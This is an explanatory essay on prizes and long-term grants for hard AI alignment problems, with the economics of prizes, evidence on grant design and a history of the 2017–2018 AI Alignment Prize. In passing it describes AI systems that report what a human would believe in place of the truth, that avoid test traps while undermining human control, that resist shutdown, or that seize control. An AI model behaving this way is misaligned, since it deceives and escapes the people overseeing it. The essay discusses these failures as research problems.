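# Prizes and Long-Term Grants for Hard AI Alignment Problems

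## Why funders offered money for hard alignment problems

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In much of the work on existing systems, researchers find an unwanted behaviour, change the training, and check whether the behaviour went away. Other work concerns AI far more capable than today's, where this cycle may break down because people can no longer tell good behaviour from bad by looking. A similar concern led the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, to fund alignment research. Methods that work on current models may fail as systems become more capable and autonomous, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026).

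Since 2017, several funders have offered money for work on the parts of alignment they consider hardest. Some ran contests with cash prizes, and others paid researchers in advance. Much of this funding stems from a suspicion that ordinary jobs, grants and publications push researchers toward questions that give results quickly, and that the questions that matter most for very capable AI rarely do. People in the field disagree about how far this is true and what it would imply.

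### What makes a problem hard

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond while its owners watch through a camera. The system predicts what will happen in the room, so it internally tracks where the diamond is. To get at this information, the owners train an extra component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and they reward it when its answers match what they can establish themselves. Then a thief hacks the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond, and steals it. A reporter that passes on what the system represents will say the diamond is gone, while one that has learned to predict what a person watching the video would believe will say it is still there. The owners' rewards could not have distinguished the two reporters, because both would have given the same answers while the camera worked.

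The example comes from *ELK prize results* (2022) by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research. ARC uses the diamond to explain a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training a model to answer truthfully about what it knows, even where humans cannot check.

When sponsors call a problem hard, they usually mean roughly that they think someone must solve it for much more capable AI and that no accepted method exists. ELK is also hard to test. A researcher who invents a way to train honest reporters cannot simply run it and check the result, because in the failures that matter the video looks fine. Staging a theft would help a little, since the researcher would then know the truth, but a very capable system might behave differently outside staged tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) raised the same worry four years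 later in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). ARC wants to know whether a system would undermine human control in unusual situations, but running the system on a huge number of inputs may not settle this, because a highly intelligent system may not fall for the traps.

Experts disagree about which alignment problems count as hard. The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards, a pair of contests that opened in November 2022, chose goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues an unintended goal, and the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its own shutdown button. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022) ranked both among the most important problems in alignment and said the organisers knew of only a handful of serious attempts to solve them. A researcher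 who had written several papers on corrigibility, an agent's openness to correction, replied in the comments that the technical side was mostly solved and that the open question was how to force companies to use the solutions.

### The incentive argument

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a well-known argument that the field neglects its hard problems in *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022). The hard problem he had in mind was that, as he expects, an AI's abilities will at some point start to carry over to situations far outside its training, but its good conduct will not. He reviewed about a dozen research plans and concluded that most assumed this problem away or tried to go around it. He made a few exceptions, including some theoretical work on how minds form concepts and any interpretability research (the study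 of a network's inner workings) ambitious enough to let people reshape an AI's goals. He thought the problem was "normally hard" and feared "death by problem not assailed", meaning that people would die because the problem had not been tackled.

This is weak evidence as a survey. Soares wrote most of the dialogues himself, with imaginary versions of his colleagues, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. The verdict also depends on the assumption that capabilities will jump ahead in this way. Someone who expects them to grow gradually while training continues will find many of the same plans sensible.

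Soares said little about why the hard problems were neglected. John Wentworth, a theorist whose work Soares counted among the exceptions, proposes a cause in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see, and he calls their habit "streetlighting". Most of his explanation is a selection effect, which he illustrates with two invented newcomers.

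Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees, and each has a few months for research through a training programme or a short grant. Alice spends hers on ELK. She comes to understand much better why it is hard, correctly concludes that she has no way to make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. She might instead burn out, or her funders might stop paying because she has produced nothing. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces some small, tangible outputs and feels he is making progress, so he continues, and his funders keep supporting him.

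Nobody in this story is being foolish. Alice is right that she is stuck, and a funder with a hundred applications needs some basis for choosing among them. The funder can easily see that Bob is making progress on his question, but it is very hard to tell whether that question bears on the safety of much more capable systems. A short contract makes this worse because the funder has to judge the work sooner, when research on a hard problem has no results to show.

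Publication and hiring can also push researchers toward easier problems. A paper needs a finished result, so researchers who need papers have reason to pick questions they can finish. Laboratories whose safety work is mostly engineering have reason to hire people who make fast progress on well-specified tasks, and those people may keep choosing such tasks. Wentworth adds that a chief executive who wants to race ahead and also needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt the theory of alignment most compatible with racing, regardless of which theory is correct. If these pressures persist across a field for some years, most of its members will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems are valuable.

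The mechanism is plausible, but Wentworth presents it as a model, with made-up people and no figures on careers or grants, and he says he takes the prevalence of streetlighting as given. Better support comes from Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, paid for the earliest of the alignment prizes, and rejects much of the surrounding pessimism. He wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) as a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. In it he agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people gravitate to whatever is most tractable without being picky about what it helps with. He also gives a reason why alignment should suffer from this more than other subjects. Researchers elsewhere choose benchmarks they can improve on, or theoretical questions that existing techniques can just about answer, whereas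 people took up alignment because it was important, without anyone first checking that it was soluble.

Wei Dai later made a stronger version of the argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai argues that company leaders are unlikely to release a system while it has a safety problem they understand, but that problems that are obscure or that they overlook don't delay release. Work on the well-understood problems may therefore have low or even negative value, because it brings release closer while the obscure ones remain. Dai mostly recommends making obscure problems understandable to more people, which a public contest might do even if no entrant solved anything.

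Wentworth also describes a problem that money might not solve. In Wentworth's example, Carol, who also takes up ELK, notices that tampering with the sensors removes the feedback that ordinary research depends on. She briefly wonders whether one could manage without trusting the sensors at all, sees no starting point, and drifts back to an easier version of the question. A longer contract would give her more time to work on the easier version. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, instead of the undergraduates who arrive through effective altruism student clubs, and letting them form their own community. A funder who accepts the whole diagnosis therefore has reason to expect more from money that reaches new people than from money that only relieves the pressure on those already in the field. The part about Carol is also the most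 speculative, and one later reviewer of the post dismissed it as "armchair psychologizing".

### Quick feedback as a reason to do the work

The same reviewer made a more serious objection, that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. Their time is limited and, other things equal, better spent on questions where they can make progress. Wentworth partly concedes this, noting that his selection model is compatible with the easy things being the right things to work on.

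Christiano accepts that humanity may have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but he thinks researchers can still learn before then. They already get feedback from small-scale models of alignment failures, standards of interpretability they cannot yet meet, and theoretical questions they cannot yet answer. He thinks nothing compels people to use this feedback well, since a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem not much harder. His position is more hopeful than Soares's and still leaves a role for funders.

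*Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) also gives a strategic version of this reply. Some alignment research is easier to evaluate than the rest because people can check it by experiment or by formal methods. If AI systems can safely do large amounts of that research, the results might help people automate the rest. In a footnote to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai acknowledges a related point, which he attributes to Christiano, that a well-understood problem can be a step toward an obscure one.

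The disagreement is about how much working on questions with quick feedback teaches researchers about questions without it. Counting the researchers who do each kind of work cannot settle this. The recent history of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests that a question can at least gain quick feedback over time. By 2026, ARC thought it could make progress on some of its core problems by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", meaning making repeated small improvements to a score. It is betting that methods for predicting the average output of tiny, untrained neural networks can be extended, step by step, to answer safety questions about trained ones. That would give a hard problem quick feedback, but if the methods don't extend that far, contestants will have improved a score that has little to do with safety.

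The incentive argument also doesn't show which neglected problems are worth funding. Researchers avoid some questions because slow work hurts their careers, and others because the questions are confused or have no answer. Both kinds attract few people, produce few papers and show no progress, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. Past failure is a poor guide too. Christiano notes that society has put very little total effort into alignment, so one institute's failed attempt to find a formula for corrigibility is weak evidence that none exists. Sponsors therefore need a reason to fund each problem they name beyond the fact that hardly anyone works on it.

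### The terms and the programmes

A sponsor pays a prize after the work is done, for a result the judges accept. A funder pays a grant before or during the work, to support a plan and the people behind it. The difference matters for Alice, who could not have supported herself while working for a prize she might not win.

A retroactive prize rewards work that its author finished before the sponsor announced the prize. The AI Alignment Prize, which Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) announced on the community website LessWrong, accepted only entries first published online between 3 November and 31 December 2017. An author could still enter a draft finished before the announcement by publishing it online for the first time during that period.

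Counterfactual work is work that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the prize or grant. If a grant keeps Alice on ELK for another year when she would otherwise have left, that year of work is counterfactual, but if Bob wins a prize for a paper he was about to publish anyway, his paper is not, however good it is. A sponsor who wants to correct the incentives has to care more about whether the work is counterfactual than about the quality of the winners.

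The sponsors' stated aims overlap only partly with the incentive argument. Mowshowitz and Slepnev called safe alignment a "difficult, important and under-studied problem" years before Soares and Wentworth published their essays. The AI Alignment Awards, which Soares and Wentworth advised, were mainly for people who had never done alignment research, and the organizers hoped to find promising newcomers as well as make progress. AISI describes its aim as removing barriers, and lists people, time, computing power and collaboration among what it funds.

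LessWrong puts the total for the AI Alignment Prize at $50,000, but the four rounds it lists add up to $60,000. The AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry but paid no more than $16,000 for any entry, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023). ARC's 2026 contest began with a planned pool of $100,000, which the organisers had raised by June, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

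| Programme | Dates | Sponsor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | November 2017 to December 2018 | Paul Christiano | $60,000 |
| ELK prize | January to February 2022 | ARC | $274,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | November 2022 to May 2023 | Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation | Up to $100,000 per prize offered |
| Alignment Project | Launched July 2025; first grants February 2026 | AISI with government, company and charitable partners | £27 million |
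| ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge | May to October 2026 | ARC, with the contest platform AIcrowd | More than $150,000 |

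## Choosing between paying for a result and paying for time

Suppose Alice, the newcomer who got stuck on ELK, is considering working on the problem for one more month. She would give up $8,000 in pay from other work, and she thinks she has a 2% chance of producing something that judges would accept. A grant would pay her the $8,000 whether or not she succeeds, so the funder would bear the loss if the month produced nothing. If the funder offered a prize instead, Alice would bear that loss.

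### The entry condition

If a prize is V, a researcher's chance of winning it is p, and the work costs c, the attempt earns pV on average. A researcher motivated only by money enters if pV is at least c, so the prize must be at least c/p. For Alice, that is $8,000 divided by 0.02, or $400,000.

A prize is still no cheaper than paying for the same research directly. A funder who paid for fifty months like Alice's would also spend $400,000 and get one solution on average. The main differences are who bears the loss and who estimates p. A grant-maker has to guess it from a proposal. With a prize, researchers judge their own chances, so someone with a good idea and no credentials can pursue it without persuading anybody first. Overconfident people will enter too, but the sponsor pays them nothing if they fail.

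A day's work costs Alice about $400, so if a day gave her a 2% chance of winning, she would enter for a $20,000 prize. A month's work for the same prize would make sense only if her chance was at least 40%. Small prizes therefore favour short attempts, mostly by people who already have an idea and need a day to write it up. That is fine if the sponsor wants to collect existing ideas. But some problems take long work to solve, and a day spent on one of those has far less than a 2% chance of winning. If the chance were 0.1%, the prize would have to be $400,000 to justify even one day's work.

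In a crowded contest, the chance of winning is also lower than the chance of solving the problem. Suppose fifty people each spend a month, each has an independent 2% chance of a solution, and those who succeed split the prize. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Each entrant can then expect about 1.3% of the prize, so the prize has to rise to roughly $630,000 to cover each person's $8,000 of work. In the remaining 36% of cases, the entrants have together put in $400,000 of work and the sponsor pays nobody. If they all try the same idea, more work is wasted, because fifty copies of one attempt are barely more likely to succeed than one. A grant-maker can see the overlap in the proposals and fund different approaches.

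Most people also dislike risk, which matters a great deal when the odds of winning are long. Economists often model this by assuming that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. Under that assumption, someone with a million dollars, counting future earnings, who faced Alice's costs and odds would enter for a prize of about $490,000, not far above the original figure. If Alice has only $20,000 in savings and no other resources, the same calculation gives a prize of more than a quadrillion dollars. Nobody should take that number literally, but it suggests that a prize can't buy a month of work from someone who can't afford to go a month without pay.

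Entrants get more than money. Alice learns something from a month on ELK even if she loses, and a win would help her career. Let L be the value to her of what she gets from entering whether or not she wins, and R the value of the reputation she gets from winning. She then enters if p(V + R) + L is at least c. At a 2% chance of winning, a dollar of L adds as much to her incentive to enter as fifty dollars of prize money. If she values the learning at $6,000, the prize she needs falls from $400,000 to $100,000. Useful comments on losing entries would raise L and benefit entrants who get no prize money.

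These other rewards can be worth far more than the prize. In the $10 million X-Prize for suborbital spaceflight, 26 teams together spent more than $100 million, according to *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011). Even if one of them was certain to win and all had equal chances, each team could expect only about $385,000 in prize money, while the average team spent more than $3.8 million. Either the teams badly misjudged their odds or they mostly wanted something other than the prize money.

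### When a prize is possible at all

A sponsor can offer a prize only if someone can recognise the result, and the prize will attract work only if capable people can cover their own costs until they achieve it.

The Royal Agricultural Society of England, whose contests Brunt and colleagues studied, judged machines by testing them. Its engineer invented an instrument to measure the force needed to pull each plough. In 1877 the society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves, tested the entries in a field, and withheld the medal because none worked well enough. An improved machine won it the next year. These trials were expensive, at about £2,000 a year by 1878, but they gave inventors a clear idea of what a machine had to do to win.

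Disputes can arise even when the result is measurable. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for an instrument to find longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem during the 1750s, after decades of work, and then argued with the authorities over the prize's conditions until they paid him part of the money in 1773.

ELK has no equivalent of a field trial, so a sponsor has to pay for something easier to recognise, such as a proposal that survives expert criticism or a good score on a smaller, measurable question. The contest then rewards progress on the hard problem only to the extent that the substitute measures it.

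It is also harder for alignment researchers to finance their own work than it was for inventors of farm machinery. An inventor who built a plough for the society's show could sell ploughs afterwards, whether or not it won. A theorist with an idea about honest reporters has no product to sell, though the idea might help her get a job. Prizes will therefore tend to reach people with salaries, savings or spare time.

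### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The society's contests ran from 1839 to 1939 and provide some of the best historical evidence on prizes. It announced most of them a year ahead. Inventors entered 15,032 inventions and won 1,986 awards. The cash prizes were modest, averaging about a third of the sale price of one unit of the winning machine.

Brunt and colleagues compared entries within each category of machine as the prizes changed. Doubling the prize money was associated with 7% more entrants, and adding one medal with 12% more. When they separated the number of cash prizes from their average value, doubling the number was associated with 23% more entrants, while raising the average value was associated with no increase, and possibly a slight decrease. The most likely explanation is that inventors wanted a win they could advertise to buyers.

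More entrants need not mean more invention, so Brunt and colleagues also counted patents. They found no clear effect over the whole century, but they did find one between 1856 and 1872, when the society rotated its prizes through three groups of machines on a fixed three-year schedule. The results from this period are more trustworthy because the society could not aim its prizes at whatever inventors were already working on. Doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1% more patents, an extra medal with about 8% more, and a gold medal with 12% to 16% more. The gold medal estimate rests on few cases, since the society announced only 16 in the century.

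The extra patents might not all be extra inventions. Some inventors may have patented machines only because they were about to show them in public, or delayed their work to fit the rotation. Others may have switched from categories without a prize. In the working paper, Brunt and colleagues concluded that such switching could not explain the increase, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), accepts that switching explained part of it. Most sponsors would see this as a drawback, but a sponsor who thinks researchers crowd into easy problems would want them to switch.

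Patenting also rose among inventors who never entered the contests. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the announcements pointed these inventors to areas worth working on. A list of alignment problems with prizes attached might have a similar effect, if researchers trust whoever drew it up.

### Manso's case for tolerating early failure

Grants have a different weakness. Once Alice has the money, the funder can't easily tell whether she is working on ELK, has drifted to an easier question as Carol did, or is doing very little. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), Manso asked how to pay someone in this position so that they try something new.

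In Manso's model, an agent works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the agent can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method with an unknown one. The new method at first seems less likely to succeed than the conventional one, but after a single success it seems more likely to. Exploring means trying the new method first, keeping it if it succeeds, and otherwise going back to the conventional one. Exploiting means using the conventional method in both periods. The employer sees the results but not which method produced them.

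Let a be the conventional method's chance of success, e the new method's chance at first, and q its chance after one success. Exploring yields e + eq + (1 − e)a successes on average, and exploiting yields 2a. Exploring is therefore at least as good when e is at least a/(1 + q − a). With a at 50% and q at 90%, this threshold is about 36%. The new method is worth trying even though it will probably fail, because the agent can use what the attempt reveals. A longer working life or colleagues who could use the discovery would lower the threshold further.

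The employer must now give the agent a reason to explore. A bonus for early success encourages the agent to use the conventional method, which is more likely to earn it. The cheapest contract that gets the agent to explore therefore pays nothing for a success in the first period. It pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure, so an agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

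When the new method is very unlikely to work, the best contract may even pay for an early failure, because failing in the first period is better evidence that the agent explored than succeeding in both periods would be. But shirking also produces failures, so the employer must also promise a large enough reward for later success that the agent prefers working to shirking.

A series of short contracts can't reproduce this arrangement, because within a single period the employer can only reward success, which favours the conventional method, or failure, which favours idling. If the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will get the agent to explore. This supports the complaint about grants that last a few months. It is less clear from the model whether a funder should threaten to stop paying after an early failure, because the threat discourages idling but also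 makes the conventional method more attractive.

Prizes and grants each supply only part of what Manso recommends. A prize rewards eventual success but gives the researcher nothing to live on until then, while an ordinary grant supports the researcher during the work but pays nothing extra for success. A funder could come closer to Manso's recommendation by combining several years of secure support with a later reward for success, such as a renewal or a retroactive prize.

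Some laboratory evidence supports the combination. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, Ederer and Manso gave subjects a task in which they could explore or stick with what they knew. Subjects whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success innovated more and performed better than those on fixed wages or standard performance pay, which rewarded every success as it came. Fixed wages also did better than performance pay. Groups on fixed wages ended up with the best location in the task 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those on performance pay, according to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*.

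The model is harder to apply to ELK. In the model, the agent and employer both learn after each period whether the work succeeded, and Manso concludes that timely feedback is essential for exploration. After two years of work on ELK, a researcher and their funder may have no comparable signal. Under the contract, the funder should forgive early failure and pay for late success, which is hard to do if nobody can tell whether the work has succeeded.

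### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The best-known evidence from working scientists comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which studied biomedical researchers appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American research funder. HHMI gave them renewable five-year terms and let them change direction. The first review was lenient, and those who lost their appointment still got two years of phase-out funding. The comparison group held grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose standard grant, the R01, funds a specific project. Azoulay and colleagues described a typical R01 as lasting three years and being hard to renew after a failure.

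HHMI chooses exceptional scientists, so a simple comparison with other scientists would mostly have reflected how it selects them. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the investigators before their appointment. By their preferred estimates, HHMI support increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number of papers among the top 1% most cited by 96%.

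The investigators also produced 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the least-cited work they had published before their appointment. Taking bigger risks should increase both hits and flops. If HHMI had merely picked rising stars, that could explain the extra hits, but the extra flops would be surprising. The investigators' papers also used newer keywords, and a wider range of journals cited them.

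Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting people who were about to take risks anyway. The science blog Nintil raises this objection in detail. Before weighting, the investigators already had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group. The measured characteristics also explained only about 16% of the variation in who got an appointment. HHMI interviewed its candidates, and an interviewer may notice much that a publication record leaves out. Azoulay and colleagues also used a statistical method less vulnerable to earlier trends, and it reduced the estimated effect on top papers from 96% to 43%.

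Nintil also disputes the description of NIH grants as short, since fewer than a tenth of R01 grants ran for three years or less. Even if the whole effect is real, grant length may not have caused it. Myers and Tham (2023) point out in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* that HHMI awards were also larger and generally had fewer constraints, so it is difficult to credit any one feature. The HHMI study supports giving the whole package to elite biomedical scientists, but it is weaker evidence for giving long contracts to newcomers in a theoretical field.

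The NIH's Pioneer Awards take a similar approach, paying $500,000 a year for five years on the strength of a five-page essay, letters and an interview. *Evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award Program-DP1* (Anderson, 2013) summarises a comparison of 35 Pioneer Awards with R01 grants to similar researchers. Outside experts who didn't know how the work was funded rated the Pioneers' papers as more innovative and of higher impact. The Pioneers also published more per grant, but no more per dollar, because the matched grants cost about half as much. Either the freedom or the extra money could therefore explain the better ratings. Many of the ideas might also have gone ahead without the award, since Nintil describes an earlier evaluation in which about 80% of unsuccessful applicants pursued their ideas at least in part.

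### What longer grants change

Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effect of grant length. They surveyed professors at major American research universities, asking how a hypothetical grant of randomly assigned size and duration would change their work. Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects only if they had tenure, but reduced the emphasis on speed for all of them. Making a grant 15% to 30% larger or longer changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

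This result weakens the case for lengthening grants alone, but it does not rule out benefits from a programme like HHMI's. The hypothetical grants were worth at most $2 million. GEN's *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work* reports that HHMI's more recent awards are worth roughly $11 million over seven years. The professors were also predicting their own behaviour, and people may not know how several secure years would change their ambitions.

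The tenure result suggests that a longer grant encourages risk only when the researcher has a safe job to return to, which is a problem for a funder who wants to help people like Alice. Evidence from the European Research Council points the other way. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study by Veugelers and colleagues, which found that early-career scientists who won the council's grants were more likely to do risky research than applicants who missed out. The study found no such effect for advanced researchers. The two results may be compatible, since winning any grant can matter a great deal to a young scientist even if an extra year of funding does not. But the winners may also have already differed from the unsuccessful applicants.

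Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's terms affect who applies more than what recipients do with the money. The average professor in their survey would give up only about $50,000 in grant money for an extra year of funding. Those who valued time more needed less equipment, had fewer other sources of funding, or were more averse to risk. A long, modest grant should therefore appeal to theorists with no other funder who need little beyond a salary, but also to cautious people. A funder looking for long shots would have to tell these two groups apart when choosing among applicants.

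## Setting the size and schedule of a prize: the AI Alignment Prize, 2017 to 2018

A prize sponsor has to decide how much to offer, how long to keep the contest open and whether to promise another. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, two writers on LessWrong, made these decisions four times in fourteen months for the AI Alignment Prize. Paul Christiano, the funder, had the final say on the winners.

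In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 in total for new ideas about aligning AI that is smarter than humans. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic and of any length, but work on the dangers of existing systems did not qualify. The organisers guaranteed the winner at least $2,500 and said they might comment on early entries so that entrants could improve them before the deadline. Their only stated plan for the future was to award more prizes if this one succeeded.

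The response surprised the organizers. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement*, reported more than 40 entries and tripled the payout to $15,000. They opened a second round the same day, promising at least $10,000 in prizes, and ended up paying $15,000 again. Entries then dropped sharply. The third round had only 12 participants (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), so the organizers kept the fourth open for more than five months instead of two and a half. It drew ten entries. In January 2019 Mowshowitz and Slepnev paid out $20,000 and closed the prize, explaining in *Announcement* that participation had slowed from round to round and that the prize wasn't worth continuing in its current form.

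| Round | Open | Entries | Promised minimum | Paid | Prizes | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | About 40 | $5,000 | $15,000 | 6 | $375 |
| 2 | 15 January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 5 | $405 |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | 12 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2 | $833 |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 4 | $2,000 |

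The fall may be slightly smaller than it appears, because the organisers counted entries in the first two rounds but participants in the third, and one person could submit several pieces until the fourth round.

### Why fewer rivals did not attract more entrants

The payout per entry rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell by three quarters. A commenter on the closing post had expected the decline to correct itself, because fewer entries would give each entrant a better chance of winning and so draw people back until the number settled above zero. Slepnev thought that prestige attracted people more than money did, and that a contest with fewer entries carries less prestige, so each fall would lead to another.

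People deciding whether to enter the fourth round did not know it would pay $2,000 per entry, so the payouts are not a fair test of this disagreement. They knew only the promised minimum and the previous round's turnout. On those figures, an average entrant could expect about $250 in the second round, $270 in the third and $833 in the fourth. The expected reward tripled before the last round and the time allowed more than doubled, yet slightly fewer people entered. This is only weak evidence against the commenter, because the change from twelve entrants to ten might be the levelling off that the commenter predicted.

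An average share is also a poor guide to any one person's chances, because the judges picked the best work rather than choosing winners at random. If the thirty or so people who dropped out had the weakest entries, they were unlikely to win anyway, and their leaving barely improved the chances of a newcomer who still had to beat professional researchers.

Much of the money was also announced too late to attract anyone to the round it rewarded. The four promised minimums add up to $35,000, so $25,000 of the $60,000 was a bonus that entrants learned about afterwards. Such bonuses can still attract people to later rounds by raising their expectations, and the organisers said they would increase the pool again for exceptional entries, but turnout fell by two thirds after two generous rounds.

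### What won

Most of the winning work explained or framed a problem. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) won the first round with a blog post classifying the ways optimising a stand-in for a goal can fail to achieve the goal itself. The top prize in the second round went to a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter on how misalignment can arise in agents that learn from rewards.

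Vanessa Kosoy won $7,500 in the third round for an essay setting out her research agenda. She wants mathematical guarantees about how well a learning agent will perform, including one that has to learn what people want. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* contrasts her approach, which starts from the properties a safe agent should have, with a common one that starts from a particular algorithm that might plausibly scale to human-level AI. Mowshowitz and Slepnev most liked that the essay explained why she had chosen her problems, concretely enough for others to disagree with her. According to Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she continued with the agenda as an independent researcher supported by MIRI.

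Alexander Turner won second prize in that round and a joint first prize in the next, both for work on side effects. A robot told to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid the vase. Turner's early proposal, whitelisting, penalises the robot for any kind of change that isn't on an approved list. Such a robot may also try to stop people from changing things, a flaw Turner called clinginess.

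His later proposal, attainable utility preservation, drops the list. The designer picks a set of other goals, and before each action the robot estimates how well it could achieve each of them afterwards, compared with how well it could if it did nothing. Roughly, if R(a) is the ordinary reward for action a, and Vᵢ(a) is how well the robot could pursue goal i after taking it, the robot maximises

R(a) − λ Σ |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(nothing)|

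where λ sets how heavily side effects count. Breaking the vase puts some goals out of reach, so the robot pays a penalty. It also pays one for seizing control of the building, because that would make many goals easier and a change in either direction counts.

The other joint first prize went to Garrabrant and Abram Demski for *Embedded Agency*, a series about a gap in the usual theory of rational agents. That theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and can in principle model all of it. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and may have to predict copies of itself or design its own successors. *Embedded Agency* describes the problems this creates but solves few of them. Second prizes of $2,500 went to Ryan Carey for work on corrigibility and to Wei Dai for two posts on neglected safety problems.

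### Why the entries dried up

Slepnev thought the first rounds had attracted people through novelty, which then wore off. If that were the only cause, though, most of the drop should have come in the second round, when entries barely fell. Perhaps the doubling of the promised pool hid the effect. The pool did not increase again for the third round, and the number of entries collapsed.

That timing fits another explanation from the comments a little better. An entrant suggested that about thirty people had tried early and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could write. The entrant had felt the same in the second round. Others agreed that competing with established researchers who had funding from elsewhere had come to seem pointless. They had some reason to think so, since people without an institution won $4,000 of the $15,000 in the first round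 and $1,000 of the $15,000 in the second. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner won or shared prizes worth $38,000 of the contest's $60,000.

But the same list encouraged at least one reader, who had ignored the original announcement and took the contest seriously only after seeing the first winners. The reader had argued with one of them on LessWrong and thought of that winner as an equal. The reader credited the change to a sense that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs, and was confident that the money had nothing to do with it.

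Slepnev also blamed the size of the prize, in both money and prestige. He thought nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, and that a prize large enough to change that would be "stupidly large" and mostly attract bad entries. The entry condition supports his first claim. At Alice's $400 a day, the $833 an average entrant could expect in the fourth round pays for about two days of work, and one LessWrong staff member said it would have taken a month to write anything likely to win. The money per entrant was rising, so low pay can't explain the decline, but the drop in prestige that Slepnev described might. When Everitt accepted his second-round prize, he said the recognition mattered more to him than the money, as an earlier winner had also said.

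Publicity may also have played a part. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists a reminder three weeks before the second deadline and none before the third or fourth. But readers gave the post that opened the fourth round 93 points, compared with 95 for the original announcement, so the community still noticed and approved of the prize.

The first rounds may also have used up a stock of half-finished ideas. Garrabrant's winning post had been sitting in his drafts, another entrant had been thinking about an idea for several months, and a third revived a blog that had been inactive for four years. If the early rounds did use up old ideas, the later rounds show roughly how much new work $10,000 could attract, and the organisers were wrong to treat the first two as the normal level. One commenter came close to this view, arguing that the last two rounds looked like a reasonable steady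 state for a prize of that size.

### Whether the prize changed what people did

Garrabrant said his post had been about a fifth written for months, and he probably would not have finished it without the prize. Finishing it also got him writing in public, which led to his later posts. Kosoy thought she would probably not have written the agenda essay without the prize, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, and the prize seemed a suitable occasion for an essay that had none. She later thought she had been right to write it regardless of the prize.

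These are the best cases for the prize. Both researchers described their motives after the organisers had paid them, although Garrabrant had already thanked the organisers for the push when he submitted his entry. Both were working on alignment before the contest. The prize got them to write up their ideas for other people, which is valuable and much cheaper than getting someone to take up a new problem.

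Turner's account is less favorable to the prize, since an internship, a course and a criticism from Demski seem to have contributed at least as much to his work. The LessWrong staff member had observed that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had financial support that let them concentrate on it. Turner replied that he had developed whitelisting in his spare time, for perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months, while studying and doing research on molecule design. But he had developed it for an internship application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and extended it for a statistics course. The essay on clinginess took about thirteen hours and began with Demski's criticism. By the time CHAI (2019) reported his second win, Turner was a former intern there.

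Several people who didn't enter said the prize had changed nothing. One considered writing more to compete for the money but did no extra work. Another had decided that the prize mostly paid for research that would have happened anyway, and forgot about it until it closed.

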